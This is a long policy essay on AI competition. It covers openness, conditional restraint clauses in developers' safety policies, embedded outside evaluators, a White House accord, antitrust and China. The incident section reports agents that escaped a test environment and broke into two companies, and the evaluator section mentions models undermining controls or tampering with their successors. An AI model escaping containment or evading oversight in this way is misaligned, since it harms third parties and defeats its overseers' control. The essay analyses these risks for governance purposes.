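Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) judged several kinds of openness separately. He thought openness about safety techniques was unambiguously good, provided it does not reveal too much else. He also generally welcomed openness about goals and governance, because developers that expect to gain from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare, but he noted that it makes the race worse in some theoretical models.

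He was most worried about disclosing science and source code. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them are near the frontier. Suppose a method of controlling an AI takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. In a close race, a team that does this work may lose its lead to a less careful one. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. A close race also rules out precautions that make the AI less effective. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can use it and stay ahead.

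Bostrom weighed these dangers against several benefits. Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise advanced AI. Letting outsiders examine a system may improve its safety more than its performance, because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability. Tests correct their mistakes about capability sooner. Companies that let researchers publish also find it easier to hire them. He called his conclusions tentative, but counted the loss of the option to pause as an important drawback.

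The harm from openness depends on timing. If dangerous AI is far off, whatever a developer publishes today will probably have spread by the time it matters, so openness about science does little harm. A developer could publish openly at first and stop later, but then its early openness would not be a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. In 2023 Anthropic said that it rarely published its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. A planner who thinks, as Amodei does, that dangerous AI may be only months away has even less reason to count on an early period when publishing is safe.

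### Selective sharing and its difficulty

Karnofsky argues that Magma should share information freely if it mainly makes AI safer, and be careful with information that would speed up other developers. If an incautious developer obtained the weights of a powerful but misaligned Magma model, it could deploy the model without much further work. If it instead learned where misalignment and security holes tend to come from, it might change its training and fix its security holes.

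Most information is harder to classify. Karnofsky expected knowledge of how to avoid misaligned AI to overlap with knowledge of how to build powerful AI, and evidence about the size of the risk to overlap with evidence of how powerful AI is becoming. For example, researchers began training models on people's approval of their answers partly to make the models follow human wishes, but the technique also made chatbots much more useful to customers. Safety tests can help rivals too, because a set of automatically graded hacking tasks is also a training environment, which developers pay for.

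Karnofsky suggests sharing such dual-use information with cautious developers, case by case, without making it public. The delay formula shows why this could work. It can take the form

*pL* + *q* · (*pR* − *pL*)

where *q* is again the chance that the rival gets there first, so a faster rival adds danger only in proportion to how much more dangerous its system is than the leader's.

In the invented example with a three-month delay, *pL* was 0.15 and *q* was 0.10. If sharing a method raises *q* to 0.20 and changes nothing else, total risk rises by 1.5 percentage points when the rival is careless (*pR* = 0.30), but by only 0.2 points when it is nearly as careful as the leader (*pR* = 0.17).

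The formula also applies to methods that make a rival both faster and safer. If a method lowers the careless rival's *pR* from 0.30 to 0.22, the difference in danger falls from 0.15 to 0.07, so sharing the method lowers total risk as long as *q* stays below about 0.21. This calculation assumes the leader will not hurry in response to a faster rival.

Karnofsky leaves open how to decide who counts as cautious. A rival can promise caution to get the information, and a careful company can replace its leaders. A planner can look at how a company protects its own weights, whether outsiders have tested its models, and what it did when a test went badly. Security matters even if the company has good intentions, since a thief can steal a shared method from the recipient as easily as from the leader.

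Competitors also need legal arrangements that let them share information. Karnofsky thought in 2022 that companies should probably already be setting these up. He thought the same of internal rules about spreading news of exciting new capabilities, because hype could draw incautious developers into the field.

### The case for publishing what models can do

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped start ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, was much less worried about hype. In 2023 he argued that sharing information about the abilities and limits of language models would significantly reduce risk, even if it attracted more investment. He was thinking especially of agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. He wanted testers to share tasks, results and frank descriptions of strengths and weaknesses. He also supported sharing small improvements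 in agent design if testers could not easily separate them from the results.

Christiano's main reason for sharing information about AI capabilities was that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. How well a company should guard its weights depends on how much harm a leak could do, which depends on what the model can do. Even a careful developer may wrongly assume that its model cannot tell a test from real use, and trust the test too much. Governments also react largely to what AI can do. Christiano guessed that realistic gains in people's understanding of AI could cut risk by tens of percent.

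He expected publication to speed up AI only a little. Developers already know roughly what their language models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. The developers pushing hardest were also running short of chips and trained scientists, so extra enthusiasm would speed them up less and less. He offered a "wild guess" that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harms.

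Part of the lost time might also come back. If developers neglect easy improvements to agents, they will make them all quickly once the commercial incentive is strong enough. Making some of them earlier leaves fewer to make then. Christiano estimated that speeding up progress by one day in this way gives back about half a day later on, and found values from 0 to 0.9 days plausible. If half a day comes back, the trade breaks even when a later day is worth twice as much as a day now. That was roughly his estimate for technical safety work, and he thought later days were worth even more for policy. If 0.9 days come back, a later day needs to be worth only 11% more. If no time comes back, the trade is always a loss.

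Christiano also thought better agents were good for safety because they work through steps that people can read and judge. A commenter on his post, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, agreed that sharing was probably good overall but expected developers to rely more on training models on whole tasks with reinforcement learning. The industry's later shift towards reinforcement learning fits the commenter's forecast better, but Christiano's case for publishing test results does not depend on this point.

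Another critic objected that nobody had a workable plan for responding to the news that AI had become dangerous. If so, the news is of little use. Events in 2026 partly support Christiano. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos Preview pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But a government may still respond badly to information, as the hurried restriction of Fable that summer showed.

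Many specialists shared Christiano's general view. Open Philanthropy asked 47 senior people working on AI risk about its plan to fund better measurement of language models. Thirty replied, 25 of them positively. A survey like this can show that a funder is not going against opinion in its field, but it cannot show that the field is right.

### When information makes a race worse

The best-known argument for secrecy comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which first appeared as a technical report in 2013. The paper finds that knowledge of capabilities adds danger, even if capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety. For two bitterly opposed teams whose capabilities can fall anywhere in a range four times as wide as the safety scale, the chance of disaster is zero if they know neither team's capability, about 8% if each knows only its own, and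 about 23% if each knows both.

A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety only if that capability is in the lower half of the range. The winner therefore cuts safety only when both teams are in the lower half, which happens a quarter of the time. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner cuts safety whenever those capabilities are close, which happens 44% of the time.

These results assume that the slightest advantage is certain to win the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. States that learn they are far apart may then compete less, while states that learn they are close may cut corners on safety. In an earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in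 highly decisive races, where a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory. When luck matters more, states gain less by cutting safety to edge ahead, and it is usually safer for them to know where they stand.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion about secrecy, because a firm that has agreed to slow down can keep racing if its progress is hidden. If the agreement limits both firms to half speed, and they release models six months after developing them, a firm that cheats gains three months of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release, for instance to evaluators placed inside the company.

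Both conclusions can hold, because the firms in the two models learn different things at different times. Armstrong's teams learn how capable everyone is before they make their single choice of safety level, so they can use the information only to judge how much they would gain by cutting safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know they start level and can react to each other later. Each needs to know whether its rival is still keeping to its pace, because the threat of a renewed race deters cheating only if the other firm would notice soon enough.

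A planner should treat information about a developer's position differently from information about its conduct. Exact scores for an unreleased model reveal the developer's position. The start dates of its training runs and the computing power they use show whether it is keeping a promise.

American developers would achieve little by hiding their positions from each other, since public rankings already show that their released models are close together. If Armstrong's model applies to them, they already face most of the danger it attributes to developers knowing where they stand. The speed of their internal progress is still largely hidden, and a rival would need to know it before relying on their restraint.

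More information about conduct does not always help, as the example of slightly faster news in *Racing to Ruin* showed. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and therefore harder to reach agreements.

### The incident reports of 2026

Developers revealed a good deal about the dangers of their models in 2026, partly by choice and partly because outsiders had noticed. Two of Anthropic's announcements disclosed dangers without reporting an accident. On 7 April it made a voluntary announcement about Mythos Preview, alongside a programme to help defenders. On 4 June, Axios reports, it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

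OpenAI reported an accident on 21 July. Its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026), the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Because the attack was already public, OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent for long, so its disclosure is weak evidence that a developer would report an accident nobody outside the company had noticed.

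Sam Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to protect itself. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

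The accident would probably have alarmed people inside OpenAI even if the company had kept it secret. Other developers could learn from it only because it became public. But Axios traces the pressure for government action to the April and June announcements as well as the July report, so the petition does not show what the report achieved by itself.

Between July and September, Anthropic, Meta and Google also reported or confirmed incidents. OpenAI's report may have led to these disclosures, because reading about escaping agents gave companies a reason to search their own records, and admitting an incident is easier after a competitor has done so. But all these companies were building more capable agents during the same months, so similar accidents could have come to light anyway. A company that confirms an incident may also be responding to outsiders who already know about it.

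Readers can't tell from the order of the disclosures which explanation is right, but they could if developers reported when each incident happened, when staff found it and what made them look. If a company found an accident from the spring because it began a search after OpenAI's announcement, the announcement led to the disclosure. OpenAI's example probably mattered less if the accident happened in August and staff noticed it the same day.

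Reporting first also brings scrutiny that competitors avoid by staying silent. Requiring every developer to report would reduce this disadvantage. Karnofsky's IAIA could also help by collecting lessons from many companies and sharing them widely.

### What to publish, share or withhold

The table assumes that the leader has at least one rival it does not trust, and that outside evaluators can keep its secrets.

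| Information | Choice | Reason | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results for released models | Publish | Rivals can test these models themselves, and governments and defenders need the results | Rivals use the results to raise money, while governments and defenders do nothing with them |
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Evaluators first, then publish the general level | Defenders need a warning, but rivals do not need an exact target | Defenders learn of a dangerous ability only at release, or a rival expands its training after the announcement |
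| Test tasks | Evaluators only | Rivals could train on them, which would also spoil the test | Models do much better on these tasks than on new ones |
| Computing power in use and start dates of training runs | Evaluators only, who say publicly whether the leader is keeping its limits | Rivals need to know that the restraint is real | Rivals disbelieve the evaluators and speed up |
| Training methods, code and full reasoning | Withhold | They shorten the lead, and hidden reasoning hinders distillation | Rivals catch up just as fast, or outsiders cannot check the leader's safety claims |
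| Accidents and evidence of misbehaviour | Publish promptly | Other developers can look for the same fault, and sceptics may reconsider the danger | Another developer has the same accident, or a victim announces it first |
| Detailed logs and unrepaired security flaws | Evaluators and affected companies only, until a fix reaches users | Attackers could use them | Attackers exploit a flaw because its maintainers did not hear of it in time |
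| Methods that mainly improve safety | Publish | They make rivals' systems less dangerous | Rivals' models become more capable but no safer |
| Methods that improve safety and capability | Withhold from the public, but share with cautious developers | Speeding up a careful rival adds little danger | A recipient leaks the method or abandons its precautions |
| Goals and conditions for slowing down | Publish | Rivals cannot match a policy they do not know | The leader changes the conditions whenever they become inconvenient |

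## Making restraint conditional on what rivals do

A leader that publishes its conditions for slowing down can promise restraint that lasts only as long as its rivals also show restraint. This limits what the leader loses if no rival follows, and it may give rivals a reason to follow. It can also become an excuse for doing less.

A conditional promise needs four parts. The first is a trigger, the event that changes what the company must do, such as a rival releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons. The second is the evidence that would show the event has happened, and the third is someone to judge that evidence. The fourth is a statement of what follows if a rival stops showing restraint, including how restraint could resume. "We will slow down while our competitors do" specifies none of these, so if a competitor started one training run a week early, nobody would know whether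 the promise still held.

### What the companies have written

The oldest of these promises is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It leaves the details to each case, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

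OpenAI makes its restraint conditional on a rival's success and good character, and OpenAI itself decides whether a rival qualifies. A company that believes it is the most careful will seldom decide that a rival does. By the summer of 2026, the leading companies believed they might soon automate AI research, but they were still competing.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the capabilities OpenAI considers dangerous and the safeguards they require, works the other way round. The April 2025 revision says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. After the Hugging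 Face attack, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules, so the current text may no longer contain this clause.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 with a much firmer promise to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, but the promise was never quite unconditional. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, covered the case of a rival reaching a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

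Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the condition part of Anthropic's main policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also separated what it would do regardless of others from what it recommended for the whole industry.

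The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly says that some precautions do little good unless every relevant developer takes them, and that Google DeepMind's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

| Text | Trigger | Judge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI | OpenAI | Stops competing and helps |
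| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI, which must announce its decision | May lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level |
| Anthropic policy, version 2 | A rival reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | May lower its safeguards, and must press for regulation |
| Anthropic policy, version 3 | Anthropic has no significant lead | Anthropic | Need not pause |
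| Google DeepMind framework, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind | May not adopt its own |

In every row, the company itself decides whether its condition has been met. OpenAI's 2025 clause and Anthropic's footnote also don't specify when the company would restore its safeguards. The conditions bind a company only until it rewrites its policy, as Anthropic did.

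Anthropic's new pledge applies only when the company has a significant lead over competitors. The top American developers were usually only weeks apart in the spring of 2026, so the pledge would rarely, if ever, have applied then. Defenders can reply that a company under the same pressure would probably have broken an absolute pledge, and that an honest condition is better than a promise nobody will keep. Anthropic did postpone a training run in November, when no competitor had announced a matching delay, so its conduct can be more cautious than its policy requires.

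In his November essay, Amodei made a promise that depends on Anthropic's own opinion and has no condition about rivals. He believes AI can be built safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he holds that belief or why Anthropic would notice if it were wrong.

### Two firms that may each relax

Whether these clauses make the industry safer depends on what rivals expect. Suppose two firms each choose strict or relaxed safeguards, and each firm's outcome is scored in arbitrary units that reflect profit and the risk of disaster. If both are strict, each scores 10. If only one relaxes, it scores 12 and the other scores 5. If both relax, each scores 7.

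If the first firm promises to stay strict whatever happens, the second relaxes, because it gets 12 by relaxing and 10 by staying strict. If the first promises to stay strict only while the second does, the second has a reason to stay strict, because relaxing would soon leave both at 7. On this favourable reading, a conditional clause keeps the careful firm in business and removes the rival's incentive to be careless.

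The threat works only if the first firm notices quickly. If the second firm keeps its advantage for a fraction *f* of the period, it scores 12*f* + 7(1 − *f*), or 7 + 5*f*. That exceeds 10 when *f* is above 0.6. The threat also fails if the firms think the danger is slight. If both would score 11 after relaxing together, each prefers that to mutual strictness, and the clause only permits them to relax.

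People outside the two firms care about the total chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a strict firm has a 2% chance of causing one and a relaxed firm 10%, independently. The total chance is about 4% if both are strict, 12% if one relaxes and 19% if both do. An unconditional promise leads to the 12% outcome here, because the rival relaxes. A conditional promise leads to 4% if the threat keeps the rival strict and 19% if it fails, so it is safer only if the threat works at least 48% of the time. A planner who doubts that a rival would respond to the threat should prefer the unconditional promise, even though it is worse for the company that makes it.

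The unfavourable reading is that each firm justifies lowering its standards by citing the other's. This can happen without bad faith, even under a clause as careful as OpenAI's. Suppose both firms start at 8 on a 0-to-10 scale of safeguards, and each may go down to half a point above its rival's level. Suppose also that each rates the other a full point too low, because it knows its own precautions in detail but sees mostly the other's failures.

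The first firm rates its rival at 7 and moves to 7.5. The second then rates the first at 6.5 and moves to 7. After four moves each they stand at 4.5 and 4, and at every step the firm that moved believed it was still the more protective of the two. The slide begins only when a firm underrates its rival by more than the margin the clause requires, which here is half a point.

So the margin should be wide, and the clause needs to set a minimum level of restraint that the firm must keep whatever its rivals do. Better still, one outside body should rate both firms by the same method, which would remove most of the error.

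### The employees' letter

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asked Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI, so that restraint would be joint from the start. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Axios reports that signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accepted that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

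The letter did not commit any employer to slow down, and employees had no power to make that commitment. Its value probably lies in the information it gives rival firms. In the game theory discussed earlier, when danger is in a middle range, each firm slows if it expects the other to. More than a thousand people at competing companies said openly that they would accept a joint slowdown, which should raise that expectation. The effect is weaker than it could be because the signatories are not the executives who set training schedules.

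Some signatories were blunter than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". His colleague Alex Zhao, drawing on the Manhattan Project, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

### Evaluators as a source of evidence

Firms that want to rely on each other's restraint need evidence of what happens inside rival firms. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He called this the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

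Tests of finished models cannot replace this access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. A misaligned model might also do its worst damage inside the company before release, for example by tampering with its successor.

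Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, drew criticism. Anthropic already ran a joint business group with Accenture and would pay for the work itself. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published a letter arguing that such evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

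The arrangement with METR, the nonprofit testing organisation, is much closer to the promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Its six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture, and METR can tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

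METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish without permission. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish.

OpenAI's version followed on 16 November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their work is limited in time and subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's controls. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and expects to test its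 monitoring. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Several researchers think this falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the access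 over time.

The rules on publication are also tighter. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and thinks the assessors are well chosen, but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment.

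Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI has partly kept its own with four. Neither programme yet provides the checks that a conditional promise about speed would need. OpenAI's assessments concern alignment and safeguards, and a six-week review cannot show whether a company keeps to a limit for two years. METR is the only organisation named in both programmes, so it is the closest to a common judge. It could do that job if both companies also let it check their training runs against the limits they had promised.

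### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Gan, each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies say they are "committed to doing this" and leave legislation for later. The accord contains no penalties and does not require the companies to publish audit results.

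The accord has had some effect. OpenAI cited it as a reason for its November assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But its terms fall short of what Altman had promised earlier that month, and Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not his pledge. A company can thus come to treat a weak common standard as enough.

A voluntary agreement on speed would be harder to keep than one on audits. In Gan's model of three laboratories, each would want to speed up again as soon as all had slowed to the pace set by the best common rule. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 65% if one laboratory alone holds its research share to 5%, and to 40% if a rule holds all three to that share. These figures are illustrative and describe an invented industry, but the difference between one company's restraint and everyone's is large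 throughout.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company backing out of voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. He wants a law under which an authority could block a model's training or use if its capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Because the decision would depend on a company's own safeguards, a competitor's conduct would not exempt it.

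### Competition law

A law would also remove the antitrust obstacle to a private deal. American antitrust law is strictest about agreements between competitors to limit output or fix prices, and a pact to train smaller models or release them later could look like one. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

Antitrust law treats other cooperation more leniently under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies this test to qualifying research ventures and to setting standards. He thinks an agreement on the pace of research can be distinguished from one on prices, but he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. His model has no prices, so it cannot show whether customers would gain or lose. The law firm Crowell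 & Moring says even the accord may raise antitrust concerns because the signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards.

American regulators have treated an invitation to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepts it. An executive who announces "we will delay our next model if our two main competitors delay theirs" therefore probably takes a greater legal risk than one who says the model will wait until it passes certain tests. Companies can lower the risk by asking the government to convene their talks or to make a rule that applies to them all.

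One fair objection to letting the companies write that rule is that a common limit would tend to preserve their ranking when it began. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the danger worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Competition authorities exist partly to examine proposals of this sort, so a planner should want them involved.

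### Firms that did not sign

All six signatories are American. Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer are outside the accord. If a leading developer promises restraint only while every other developer shows it, a single unrestrained firm outside the accord can void the promise on the first day.

A narrower trigger avoids this. The leader could promise to keep its limits unless an outsider comes within, say, three months of it on the skill the limit concerns. Chinese models are four to nine months behind, so they would not yet have met that condition on general ability. An outsider might meet it on a particular skill, since open-weight models can already turn some published security fixes into working attacks.

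The response should be just as narrow. If anyone can download a model that writes exploits, the leader's refusal to help with exploits protects people less, which is the marginal-risk argument again. But the leader's protections against weight theft and its checks for misalignment matter as much as before. A rival's carelessness doesn't make the leader's AI safer, so a clause that lets the leader relax those precautions needs a much better justification than the rival's example.

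## Allowing for China and other governments

Chinese developers did not join the White House accord, and their government can respond to a leading developer in ways that a trailing company cannot. It can pay for data centres that no investor would finance, forbid its companies to publish models, send spies to steal a rival's model weights or damage a rival's data centres. It can also sign a treaty and admit inspectors, so only a government can offer a slowdown that covers a whole country.

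Governments also act on their beliefs about the race, and they may hold a mistaken belief for years. Chip controls slow Chinese developers, which lowers *q*, the probability in the delay formula that a rival gets there first. But the controls may raise *q* again if they convince Beijing that Washington means to win outright and Beijing spends more to prevent that.

### How large a lead is enough

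Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, describes two versions of that year. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls, disrupted distillation and sped up the use of American AI, and democracies set the rules for the technology. In the other, Washington has done none of this, and Chinese developers are level or nearly level with American ones. Anthropic fears that companies in such a close race would release models sooner and test them less, and that governments would hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. Anthropic also expects safety talks with Beijing to go best when the American lead is large.

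Anthropic thinks chip controls are working. It cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main chip designer, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and a study which found that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of the computing advantage adds 3.25 months to the lead, so an 11-fold advantage would give a lead of about 11 months if the follower borrows nothing from the leader. Anthropic hopes to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would take an advantage of about 13-fold to 170-fold. The 24-month figure therefore depends on Anthropic's further argument that extra chips allow more experiments, which find better algorithms, so that an advantage in chips compounds.

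The United States tightened its export controls again on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States.

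Qian doubts that any lead would be long enough for Washington to relax. People there told her that stricter controls would make the United States more comfortable with pacing, but nobody could say how big a lead would be enough. She thinks many American officials are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek's success and treat every Chinese strength as a sign that China is about to catch up.

She examines several of these supposed strengths. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, although prominent researchers have returned to China. China's supposed advantage in data matters less as developers shift computing power from pretraining on raw text to later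 training stages that need specialised data.

If Qian is right, the United States would keep building its lead and never use it to slow down. Her evidence for this psychology comes mostly from conversations and public rhetoric, and Anthropic postponed a training run in November without waiting for a longer lead, so the objection probably fits governments better than companies. A planner who wants to widen the lead first can answer the objection by stating in advance how many months' lead, over which rival and by what measure, would start the slowdown.

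### Whether there is a race to win

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing for the United States to reach first, because each advance in military AI leads to another. A country could win permanently only by conquering its rival or disabling it for good. They also think that a leader's speed helps its followers, and point out that DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months after OpenAI released the first.

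They mainly worry that belief in a race will create one. Each side sees the other's investment as aggressive and invests more in response, and developers gain an excuse to neglect safety. They accept that an American lead is worth having, but want governments to weigh its costs and benefits as they do those of medicines or cars.

Anthropic agrees that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, so the disagreement is about how long an advantage lasts. Arbel and Tokson admit that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking equipment have lasted decades, because they depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy. AI chips are made with that chipmaking equipment, so the American lead in chips may last even if the lead in algorithms does not. Arbel and Tokson's case is weakest if the first country to build self-improving AI gains a growing advantage. They expect diminishing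 returns, but nobody has yet shown which will happen.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take that possibility seriously but still oppose racing. A country that races might lose, provoke a war, or win and then lose control of the AI it built. War is a risk because AI capability is hard to measure, so each side could overrate its own chances.

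Suppose, as an invented example, that a country has a 70% chance of building superintelligence first and, if it does, a 40% chance of controlling it. Its chance of doing both is 28%. Raising the chance of being first to 90% would bring that to 36%, while raising the chance of control to 60% would bring it to 42%. This is why someone who thinks control is unlikely cares less about being first.

Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on safety both alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking China, which they think is not yet determined to race to superintelligence. Barnett and Scher's "Off Switch and Halt" goes further and proposes a halt in every country. The strongest reason for a halt is Lifland's point that control may take more time than any lead provides. The main difficulty is that each country must either trust the others to stop or be able to check that they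 have.

### What Beijing and Washington have said and done

Beijing responded more to the call for chip controls in Amodei's September essay than to its call for pacing. In Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun calls for "open, inclusive" development and warns that threat narratives and confrontation would disrupt global governance. He neither accepts nor rejects a slowdown. An editorial in Global Times, which is state-run, was blunter and called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

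Chinese officials talk about the dangers of AI. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that the head of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main intelligence agency, called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. That same weekend, a senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back others. Beijing also promotes its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and open-source models for developing countries.

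The Chinese government has denied wrongdoing over distillation. When the White House accused China in April of stealing from American laboratories "on an industrial scale", Guo said there was no evidence, according to *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims* (Zhou, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. Anthropic says China is highly motivated to lead the world in AI and has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, but also notes that China's "AI+" policy gives high priority to using AI throughout the economy. This conduct is consistent with wanting prosperity or wanting to reach superintelligence first, since either goal would lead China to spend on chips.

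Washington has been more explicit in refusing to slow down. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that negative forces were hyping dangers that would not happen, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (*中国外交部：散播AI威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, though he also said that it had some bad elements and needed watching (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). These remarks alone would give Chinese officials little reason to expect American restraint.

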